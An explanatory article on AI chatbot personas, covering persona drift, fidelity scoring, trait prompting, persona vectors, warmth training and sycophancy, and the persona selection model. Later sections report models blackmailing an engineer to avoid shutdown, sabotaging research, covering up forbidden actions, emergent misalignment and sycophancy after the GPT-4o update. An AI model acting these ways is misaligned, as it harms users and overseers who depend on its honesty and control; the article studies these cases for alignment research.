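Drift made the agents safer in one respect. Models with personas were at first more likely than the default assistant to comply with harmful requests, but this difference shrank as the persona faded. The conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in one large collection of real chats. Most of the pharmacy's customers would leave long before round 100, but companion app users might not.

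However, drift can start much sooner. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models in 28-message conversations. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about school. After every four messages, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a scale that runs up to 54. Without a reminder, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

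One proposed explanation for drift is that the persona shrinks as a share of the input as the input grows. A 300-token card makes up 30% of a 1,000-token input but 0.3% of a 100,000-token one. This is a rough picture, because models don't weight all tokens equally. Leins and colleagues also suggest that post-training favours agreeable, socially desirable replies, which would pull a model away from characters who aren't like that. They left out students with mild or no ADHD because such personas hardly drift, which fits this explanation.

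*ANIMASK* (2026) found no such decline when six models replayed stories as characters with written personas. Their scores for knowledge, relationships and traits averaged between 87 and 96 out of 100 and typically didn't trend downward. The events of a story may provide repeated cues about the character that a request for a recipe lacks. The study also excluded characters whose persona had no detectable effect from at least part of its analysis. These made up between 17% and 34% of characters, depending on the model.

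*SPASM* (2026) checks for drift by repeating questions such as how the character copes with stress. Leins and colleagues cite evidence that models can keep answering direct questions in character while their spontaneous behaviour becomes less consistent with the character, so repeated questions could miss this drift.

### Reminders

Leins and colleagues compared several ways to slow the decline using only prompts. In some conversations the software inserted a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona, and in others it repeated the whole persona. It did this either on a fixed schedule or when the symptom score had moved too far from its starting point. In another version, a monitoring model checked which symptoms had faded or become exaggerated and wrote a short instruction about them.

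| Method | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, when needed | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona, when needed | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Targeted instruction, when needed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers only the period after the eighth message, when reminders could start to work. Scores had already fallen sharply by then, so even the best method ended well below where it started.

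Repeating the persona only when drift appeared worked no better overall than repeating it on a schedule, so a developer could skip the monitoring and repeat it every few messages. The targeted instructions worked far better, but they had an advantage because the monitoring model received ratings on the same 18 symptoms that made up the final score, and could correct exactly what the judges would measure. The pharmacy would need a similar list for Margaret, with items such as "asks about allergies", and would have to check whether she also improved in behaviour that wasn't on the list.

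### How researchers score fidelity

Fidelity is how closely an agent's behaviour matches its intended character, and researchers now usually split it into parts. Luz de Araujo and colleagues scored knowledge, style and whether the character ever referred to itself as a language model. *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models* (El Boudouri, Nuninger and colleagues, 2025) assessed emotional understanding, decision-making, moral alignment and in-character consistency.

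Characters in novels change, so *ArcANE* (2026) also accounts for the point in the story. The model receives a new situation and the story up to a certain chapter. A judge scores whether the character does what it should at that stage, whether its reasons are right, and whether the right reasons would lead to that action. Behavior in chapter two that belongs in chapter twenty would lose points, even if it fits a general description of the character.

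Nearly all these scores come from language models, and the evidence on how well they judge is mixed. In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to identify the speaker in dialogues from novels, scripts and videos. The best were right about 69% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. Models that often misidentify speakers seem unlikely to notice small errors in an imitation of a character.

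Later results are more encouraging. In *EvolvingWorld* (2026), a Claude model agreed with the majority of three human raters in 90% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the aspect of the character. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores correlated with those of two human raters at 0.82 and 0.84, nearly as high as the correlation between the raters themselves (0.88). The judges were newer, but the task was also different, and choosing the better of two performances can be easy if one is plainly worse.

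Model judges are more accurate when they score specific aspects. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) tested a Llama model on a set of difficult cases. The model's accuracy was 0.04 by the strictest measure when it gave one overall verdict, and between 0.55 and 0.61 when it judged aspects such as stance or style separately. Even the higher accuracy is too low to rely on without human checks.

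### Whether longer profiles help

Fuller descriptions seem to produce more convincing characters. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) made profiles longer and more realistic, and the simulated people's Big Five scores became more stable and easier to tell apart. The way the scores changed with age also came closer to the pattern in human surveys. Each addition to the profile helped less than the one before.

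These are only questionnaire scores, though, and studies of behaviour are less favourable. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that richer personas didn't reliably make behaviour more realistic and often made the simulated people more alike. Some combinations of attributes worked much better than others. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), detailed personas were no better than generic ones at predicting where users would first click on a page.

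One reason may be that most of a long profile never comes up. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) had models play users who ask an agent for help with a computer. On average, their messages clearly expressed only 15.4% of the 11 aspects in their profiles. Some messages also contradicted the profiles, most often when an expert described as wanting every detail asked for a brief answer.

Persona text can also interfere with the task. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), the odds that a reply met a given requirement were about one-eighth as high with a persona as without one. Replies with personas were longer, but length explained almost none of the drop in odds.

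Most of these studies simulate people for research, so they are only indirect evidence about a chatbot like Margaret. Still, they suggest that each detail the pharmacy adds should have a purpose. A sentence on what she does when a customer disagrees with her is probably more useful than a paragraph about her childhood.

### User profiles and memory

Current assistants build profiles of their users as well. In 2024, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that saves notes about the user, such as their job or a preference for short answers, and in 2025 extended it to draw on past conversations. Users can also write instructions for how the assistant should respond.

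The software stores the notes separately and adds them to the input before the model replies. If there are too many notes, it can select the relevant ones, much as the Persona-Chat model gave more weight to the sentence about the cat. The pharmacy's software would add "allergic to aspirin" to Margaret's input when a customer asks about painkillers. The model could still fail to use the note, so the pharmacy can't rely on a stored allergy to produce a warning.

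Profiles raise privacy concerns. A profile gathers in one place what a person has revealed over months, and a note from a medical conversation could appear in a reply that a colleague sees. The usual safeguard is to let users inspect, correct and delete their notes. This helps with stored information, but an agent can also infer things that nobody entered. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple word-matching program could identify a speaker's profile from their side of a Persona-Chat conversation with 94.3% accuracy. Real conversations should be harder, because the Persona-Chat speakers were deliberately talking about their profiles. But the program was far cruder than a current language model, and its accuracy rose as the conversations went on.

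Memory may also make an assistant more inclined to agree with its user. Jain and colleagues (2026), cited by Leins and colleagues, found that adding context from earlier interactions can have this effect. A customer who has often complained about overcautious advice might then get less cautious advice, which would defeat the purpose of making Margaret cautious.

The restaurant bot built by Joshi and colleagues shows the risk of stereotyping. An elderly woman might prefer a casual greeting and a social media link, but the bot's rules never give her either. The researchers described these rules as extremely simplistic, and wanted to test neural networks, not to build a product. A developer might also argue that age is a reasonable basis for a first guess when nothing else is known, and that users can correct it. But many users won't realise that the bot treats other people differently, so they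 will have no reason to object.

Recording what users ask for is safer than guessing it from who they are. A vegetarian has a reason to want vegetarian restaurants, and someone who asks for formal language should get it at any age. If an agent has access to age or gender, developers can adapt the test that Brennan and Cheong proposed for an agent's own gender by changing only that entry in the user's profile and comparing the replies. For the pharmacy, a difference in greeting may be harmless, but a 70-year-old and a 30-year-old with the same allergy should both get the warning.

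## How personality is set and what else changes with it

The pharmacy made Margaret patient and cautious by writing those words in her system prompt. Developers can also train traits into a model's weights or change its activations while it produces a reply. With any of these methods, changing a trait can also change how accurate the agent is and how readily it agrees with users who are wrong.

### Prompting with trait adjectives

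Asking for a "cautious" agent leaves open how cautious it should be. Researchers who want to set a trait to a particular level combine adjectives with intensity words, as Serapio-García and colleagues did for their simulated characters. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, repeated the method with 104 pairs of opposite adjectives, each linked to a Big Five trait. "Thrifty" and "extravagant", for instance, stand for high and low conscientiousness. The procedure has four steps:

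1. Choose a trait and a direction, such as high conscientiousness.
2. Take the adjectives for that end of the trait.
3. Put the same intensity word, such as "a little", "very" or "extremely", before each adjective.
4. Join them into a sentence that starts with "I'm", add an instruction to match the description, and put the result in the system prompt.

A prompt for Margaret in this format might read:

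"Answer customers in a way that fits this description: I'm extremely responsible, extremely organised, extremely thorough and extremely careful."

The repetition is clumsy, but it lets a researcher replace "extremely" with "a little" and change nothing else. When Fitz's team checked the method with a 300-question test, prompts for low, medium and high levels moved the models' scores towards 1, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale. The models' self-descriptions therefore followed the prompts, but this is weak evidence of how the models would behave.

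Setting a trait to medium is also different from leaving it unset. Training leaves most models above or below the middle on some traits, so prompting a model for average agreeableness may make it less agreeable.

### Training a manner into the weights

Post-training gives an assistant its default manner. Developers can aim for a particular manner by choosing which example replies the model learns from and which of its own replies earn a high score.

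According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains a model on ideal replies from people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning. The reward signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

The weight of each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. Suppose a customer with an aspirin allergy insists that ibuprofen is fine. With invented scores, a reply that corrects the customer might get 1 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a reply that agrees gets 0.2 for accuracy and 1 for approval. Which reply gets the higher total depends on how much weight each signal has.

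| Weights | Reward for correcting | Reward for agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.8, liking 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Accuracy 0.4, liking 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Training favours the correction with the first set of weights and agreement with the second, although nobody asked for an agent that gives in to customers.

Anthropic treats the default character as a goal of training. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the team that works on risks from AI also develops the "ideal persona" for Claude. The company has written a constitution that describes how Claude should act, and trains models on documents about that constitution and on sample conversations.

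One default character won't suit everybody, as OpenAI noted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reported a plan to let people choose from several default personalities. A developer could build such a personality with extra training or with a hidden instruction in the system prompt. Users would see the same menu either way, but the side effects might differ.

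### Steering with persona vectors

Steering changes a model's activations directly. In 2025, Chen and colleagues used the name "persona vectors" for the directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits. To find the vector for caution, a researcher would have the model answer a set of questions with a prompt that asks for caution, then answer them again with a prompt that doesn't. The researcher would record the activations at one layer of the network during both sets of replies, average each set and subtract:

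persona vector = mean activations with the trait − mean activations without it

Both sets of replies cover the same questions in the same language, so the subtraction cancels much of what they have in common and leaves mostly the trait. The software can then add the vector while the model is writing:

new activations = old activations + strength × persona vector

A positive strength increases the trait and a negative one reduces it. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the average activations are (3, 1) with caution and (1, 1) without it, the persona vector is (2, 0). Adding this vector with a strength of 0.5 changes activations of (0.5, 2) to (1.5, 2).

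Researchers can also use the vector to monitor a trait without changing anything. They calculate how far the current activations extend in its direction:

trait score = (activations · persona vector) ÷ length of the persona vector

The dot means to multiply the matching numbers and add the results. In the example, the score is (0.5 × 2 + 2 × 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5 before steering and 1.5 afterwards. If Margaret's score for caution fell during a conversation, the pharmacy's software could flag the drop for staff.

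A persona vector may change more than the trait it is named after. If the cautious replies used to build a caution vector were also longer and more formal, adding the vector would make the agent's replies longer and more formal too. Researchers have to vary the questions and check the steered replies to find out what the vector changes.

Monitoring of this kind may become more important. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability researchers worry that a model's replies and written reasoning will reveal less as models can solve more problems without writing out the steps. Anyone with access to the model's internals could still inspect its activations.

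### Cost, precision and persistence

| Method | Cost | Precision | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Very low, and any operator can do it | Intensity words give rough levels | Can fade in a long conversation |
| Training | Requires data, computing time and a way to change the weights | Depends on what else the examples or rewards encourage | Lasts across conversations until someone retrains or replaces the model |
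| Steering | Requires access to activations but no retraining | Strength is adjustable by small amounts, but too much spoils the text | Lasts as long as the software applies it |

A pharmacy that rents a model through an online service can usually write a prompt but can't access the model's activations. Some services also offer fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's examples.

In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) tried to combine precise control with natural conversation. Their system accepts a score from 0 to 100 for each Big Five trait, and a small network turns the five scores into 64 vectors. The software places these vectors before the conversation, and the model processes them as if they were words. They form a "soft prompt", which works like a written prompt except that training sets its numbers and nobody can read it.

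The small network learned from about 46,000 conversational examples labelled with personality scores, including Reddit comments by people whose scores researchers already knew. It also learned to make the model answer questionnaires to match a target score. If the target for extraversion is 75, the right answer to a statement about being talkative is 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4 on a five-point scale. For a statement about being reserved, it is 5 − 4 × 0.75 = 2.

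Soft prompts made the dialogue less natural, so Cho's team added a second stage. The model wrote five candidate replies, and another model scored each one for naturalness and estimated the personality it expressed:

reward = naturalness − distance from the target personality

A reply with a naturalness of 70 and a distance of 20 scores 50 (70 − 20), while a stiffer reply with a naturalness of 60 and a distance of 5 scores 55 (60 − 5). Training then made the highest-scoring reply more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely.

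To test the system, the researchers gave two agents random personalities and had them talk for 10 turns. People then judged how natural the dialogue was and which agent had more of a particular trait, which guessing would get right half the time. The comparison included two earlier trained methods, PsychAdapter and DPG. The table shows the results for a small Llama model. The last column is the typical gap between the target scores and the model's questionnaire scores, which would be about 29 if the model always scored 50.

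| Method | Correct judgements | Naturalness, out of 100 | Questionnaire error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt with scores | 73.3% | 74.4 | 20.7 |
| Steering | 78.5% | 20.2 | 28.8 |
| PsychAdapter | 71.2% | 53.6 | 28.8 |
| DPG | 69.9% | 66.2 | 28.5 |
| FATE-5 | 78.7% | 67.8 | 10.5 |

FATE-5 conveyed traits as clearly as steering did, without ruining the conversation. Its advantage over a written prompt was smaller. People identified the trait about five percentage points more often but found the dialogue somewhat less natural. The models in the study were all small (8 to 13 billion weights), and larger models tend to follow written instructions better, which could narrow the gap.

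The low questionnaire error is partly due to the design, because FATE-5 was the only method trained on questionnaires, although Cho and colleagues tested it on different ones. That training also affected conversation. When they left it out, judge models identified the stronger trait 51.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the full system. Training on questionnaires can therefore help set a personality, even if questionnaires are a poor way to check it.

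How unnatural the steered dialogue sounds may also depend on how strongly the model is steered. Weaker steering would probably produce better dialogue but a fainter trait. Cho and colleagues did not measure factual accuracy or safety, so their comparison doesn't show which method least affects the rest of the model's behaviour.

### Side effects of changing traits by prompt

Fitz and colleagues looked for such disturbances by giving models personality prompts and then standard tests. The tests covered general knowledge, popular misconceptions, moral judgement, hazardous knowledge about weapons, and whether a model abandons an answer when a user rejects it. The table gives their main results for GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick.

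| Prompt | Change in score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Low conscientiousness | Safety tests down 20 to 40 in all three models, with a substantial fall in general knowledge |
| High conscientiousness | Questions about moral duties up 3.5 for GPT-4.1 and 6.9 for Llama 3, slightly down for Llama 4 |
| High extraversion | Truthfulness down 4.6 for GPT-4.1, 9.4 for Llama 3 and 6.8 for Llama 4 |
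| High neuroticism | Everyday moral judgement down 10.5 for Llama 3, with much less effect on GPT-4.1 |
| Low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism together | Everyday moral judgement down 26.4 for GPT-4.1 and 22.0 for Llama 3, with general knowledge down less than 3 |

The largest effect came from the low-conscientiousness prompt. It is also the least surprising, because the prompt was an instruction to be extremely lazy, negligent and careless. Careless answers follow that instruction, so they hardly count as a hidden side effect, but they are a risk if users can write their own characters.

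The extraversion result is more worrying because an outgoing person needn't be more prone to believing popular myths. Fitz's team suggests that extraversion is linked to managing other people's impressions, and so to deception. Alternatively, models may associate an extremely lively voice with loose, confident talk. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The results are also inconsistent. Low conscientiousness alone greatly reduced general knowledge, but a prompt that added two more unpleasant traits barely reduced it. If the trait itself harmed performance, the combined prompt should have harmed it too. The exact wording may have mattered as much as the trait. Fitz and colleagues used one prompt format and warn that small changes in phrasing can greatly change the results. They also count a test of hazardous knowledge as a safety test, although a lower score on it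 means fewer correct answers about weapons, which could make a model safer.

By contrast, the milder persona prompts in Han and colleagues' experiments barely changed models' choices, although the tasks were different. So an operator can't assume that one personality prompt is harmless just because another was. If the pharmacy makes Margaret livelier, staff should repeat the factual tests as well as read a few replies for tone.

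### Training for warmth

A warm manner is a more realistic case than a careless one because companies want it. The most careful test so far is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), published in *Nature*. It defines warmth as how far a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions.

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply with more empathy, informality and validation, and told it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, a Qwen model and a Mistral model. People rated the fine-tuned models' replies as warmer than those of the original models.

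Before and after this training, each model answered 500 questions from each of three tests and 125 from a fourth. All the questions had answers that the researchers could check.

| Test | Increase in errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinformation and conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

Making the models warmer raised their probability of error by 7.4 percentage points on average. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the test, so this was a relative increase of about 60%. The abstract gives a larger increase, 10 to 30 points, but that range doesn't describe the average effect on a plain question.

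Ibrahim and colleagues added to each question a sentence about the user's feelings, relationship with the model or reasons for asking. The gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness didn't reliably change the gap.

Warm models were also more likely to agree with false beliefs, such as a user's suggestion that London is the capital of France. When a question included a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. An upset customer who is sure that ibuprofen is safe would meet both conditions.

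### Whether warmth itself was the cause

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to its manner, so Ibrahim's team ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters rather than 877, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only slightly, to 7.0 points.

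In the best control, three of the models were trained on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. Training on rewritten conversations therefore doesn't generally reduce accuracy.

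The rewriting is a possible weakness. If GPT-4o softened some corrections while making them friendlier, the models may have copied the vagueness of those examples rather than become vague because they were warmer. The researchers compared 50 random messages with the originals, which would reveal a common problem but could miss a rare one. They also acknowledge that cold replies may differ from warm ones in ways other than warmth.

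They then tried the same warmth instructions as a system prompt, with no training. Errors rose by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama when users expressed false beliefs, but the effects were generally smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning. This matters to the pharmacy because it would use a prompt to make Margaret warm.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer two explanations for the link between warmth and inaccuracy. People often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so warm text may also contain fewer direct contradictions, and a model learns the two together. Human raters may also prefer a warm reply to a correct one during post-training. If either explanation is right, the link isn't inevitable. Developers could reward warmth and accuracy together, or train on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. The study didn't test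 these remedies.

It also didn't test commercial companion apps, whose developers may use more elaborate training. Real users may rarely combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question in one message. However, the training data were ordinary conversations, and a companion trained on more intimate ones could do worse. The result is good evidence that a simple way of adding warmth has a drawback, but how large it is in a particular product is uncertain.

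### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had a similar problem after updating GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in a release that began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

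The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The same thing happens in the ibuprofen example, where the reply that agrees with the user earns the higher reward once users' approval has enough weight.

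Before the release, some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, users in a small trial liked the new version, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. OpenAI released the model and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because people who enjoy agreement will rate an over-agreeable model highly.

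Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted the company's Model Spec, which has a section against sycophancy. A published description of the intended character therefore doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release.

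OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment by the company responsible, and it didn't report an experiment that removed one change at a time. Ibrahim and colleagues ran controlled experiments, but not on a product in use. OpenAI was also responding to what users liked, not simply training for warmth. Both cases support the conclusion that developers need to retest an agent's accuracy and how readily it agrees with users after changing its manner.

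### Whether character training carries over to new situations

Training has so far changed too much, but developers also worry that it changes too little. They worry that an assistant with a good character in ordinary chats will behave differently in situations its training didn't cover.

Earlier Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried different training data on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Before the new training, the average rate across these behaviors was 22%.

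Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and more data lowered it to about 1%.

A much smaller dataset worked just as well. In it, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, without facing temptation or taking any action itself. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader set of safety tests. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI characters reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories did not need to be about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The benefits of training on the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

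Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training that explains why an action is right and gives the model a fuller picture of its character generalises better than training on examples of good behaviour alone. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When they did not have Claude rewrite the answers to fit the constitution, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team seven months later, Lindsey is less optimistic, reporting that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions cases in which Claude and other systems directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

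These positions are closer than they seem, because Kutasov's team also found that narrow training can fail elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas similar to the test, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. The disagreement is about how widely the benefits of the better methods extend. The experiments show that they can carry over from giving advice to refraining from blackmail, a quite different task. But both are text scenarios written by researchers, and success there doesn't rule out failures in real work. The incidents Lindsey mentions show that failures still happen, but not how many more there would have been with less character training.

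One of Kutasov and colleagues' results is relevant to Margaret. In a version of the research-sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers suspect that some of the training affected only the Claude character, not the model as a whole. The result comes from one older model in one kind of dilemma, but a company that gives its assistant a new name and life story should run its safety tests on that character, because the results for the default assistant may not apply.

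## The default assistant as a persona

If training can change the Claude character without changing the model as a whole, the two must be different things. Many researchers do think of a default assistant as a character that the model plays. On this view, a model plays Claude or ChatGPT much as it plays Margaret, except that a few sentences in a prompt create Margaret, while post-training creates the default assistant.

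In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas argued that language models can represent the beliefs and goals of a text's likely writer, which helps them predict the text. The pseudonymous writer janus made a similar case the same year in *Simulators*, which distinguishes the model from the characters it simulates. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed describing chatbots as playing roles. This lets people say that a character is lying without claiming that the network intends to deceive.

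### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, turned these ideas into a theory with four claims:

1. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Some are more probable than others as the speaker of a given line.
2. In post-training, each example acts as evidence about the assistant. Characters who would have given that reply become more probable, and the others become less probable.
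3. The result is still a range of possible assistants, so chance and the conversation affect which one appears.
4. The assistant's character largely determines what the product does. To predict its behaviour, people should ask what that character would do.

The second claim resembles a standard calculation in probability:

new probability of a character = old probability × chance that this character would give the reply ÷ sum of the same product over all characters

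Suppose a developer trains a model on a reply to a coding request, and the code in the reply contains a security flaw the user didn't ask for. The numbers in the table are invented, and only three characters are included.

| Character | Probability before | Chance of adding the flaw | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 0.1% | 9% |
| Careless | 9% | 5% | 43% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 48% |

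The malicious character becomes far more probable, although only the code in the example is hostile. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters might have written it, and the probabilities would hardly have changed.

Marks and colleagues think training follows this calculation only roughly. They accept that post-training can teach new skills, and that a model sometimes stops playing the character altogether. For example, when they sent Claude Opus 4.5 only a placeholder from a programmer's template, it produced what looked like the rest of a computer program.

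### Narrow training that spreads

The best-known evidence for the theory is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in many others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能*, a Japanese summary of the paper, the retrained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. Some of these answers included the claim that AI should enslave humanity.

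*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al.) reported earlier that the effect disappeared when the training data gave a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson on security. This fits the calculation, because a helpful character would also write insecure code for a lesson. It is harder to explain if learning to write insecure code caused the effect by itself.

Marks and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to use archaic bird names. It then answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and gave the number of US states as 38. They also describe a model that learned from many written statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When the researchers told it to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although the training data had included no examples of such responses.

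However, the theory explains such results better than it predicts them. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so a model that became sloppy but stayed friendly would also have fitted the theory. If the careless character in the table had a 50% chance of adding the flaw, the malicious character's probability would rise to only about 10%. That is still ten times its starting value, and defenders of the theory can add that many flaws in the training data looked worse than ordinary mistakes. But nobody has measured these probabilities, so successful predictions would be much better evidence than explanations after the fact.

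The theory also doesn't specify how coherent the new character should be. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad material and asked each version 350 questions, ten times each. They also gave each version descriptions of a safe AI and a harmful one and asked it to choose which it resembled.

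| Training material | Questions with at least one harmful answer | Chose the harmful description |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical, financial or sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |

All the models acted harmfully, but only half described themselves as harmful, while the rest always chose the safe description. The theory fits both patterns, since a malicious character might well lie about itself, so the results give it little support. They also give developers another reason not to rely on a model's self-report.

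Harmful training may damage a model's ability to play characters at all, as well as shifting it toward a worse character. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), when models trained on harmful data answered questionnaires in character, their answers were more extreme and varied more when the same character was asked the same question again. In one large Qwen model, the activations for different personas also varied along fewer dimensions.

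### How assistants describe themselves

Some assistants write about themselves as if they were human. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. It seems unlikely that anyone trained it to do this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant is based partly on human characters and sometimes keeps their human traits, such as having a body.

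Assistants can also resemble fictional machines. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about hiding a secret goal, the model completed the line by giving its goal as making paperclips. This goal is a stock example from stories about AI takeover, and nothing in Claude's training would plausibly reward it.

These cases show that a model uses human and fictional material when it writes as the assistant. They are weaker evidence that it maintains a character with stable traits. Most writing about sugar cravings is by humans, so even a model with no such character might write "our ancestors".

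### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can look for characters in a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of simpler components called features. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study of GPT-4o in which harmful training strengthened a "toxic persona" feature. It was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the feature made the model behave worse and weakening it reduced the bad behaviour, so the feature was a cause of that behaviour.

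Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found something similar in four other models. When they strengthened individual features, models that had behaved well gave misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

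*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions for such traits, called persona vectors, in OLMo-3 within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and these mostly still worked for steering after post-training. This supports the claim that post-training selects from material learned in pretraining. But Marks and colleagues warn that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

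The default assistant also seems to be more than just another character the model can play. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Gemma model's activations when it replied as itself, when it played one of four personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and when it wrote a story. The personas kept a core of features associated with the assistant and added their own style and subject matter. The story characters lacked this core. Margaret may therefore be closer to the assistant playing a nurse than to a nurse in a novel, though the study found only 15 features that brought out the assistant.

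### Whether anything besides the character has goals

Marks and colleagues contrast two views of where a model's goals lie. If only the assistant has goals, developers can make the model safe by giving the assistant good ones, but if the network has goals of its own, a well-behaved assistant could be misleading.

One view compares the model to a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and the assistant to a friendly mask that it wears. On this view, the model has its own alien aims and plays the assistant only while doing so serves those aims. It could drop the persona in unfamiliar circumstances.

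The other picture compares the model to an operating system that runs a simulation, with the assistant as a person inside it. On this view, the system has no aims of its own for the assistant to serve, and any goals belong to the simulated characters.

There are positions in between. For example, training for user engagement could teach a model to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. The product's behavior would then be directed at engagement even if none of its characters cared about it. Dishonesty could arise in the same way. A developer might train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, and it might learn to answer such questions as a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. The product would then conceal information the model has, even though the character would be telling the truth.

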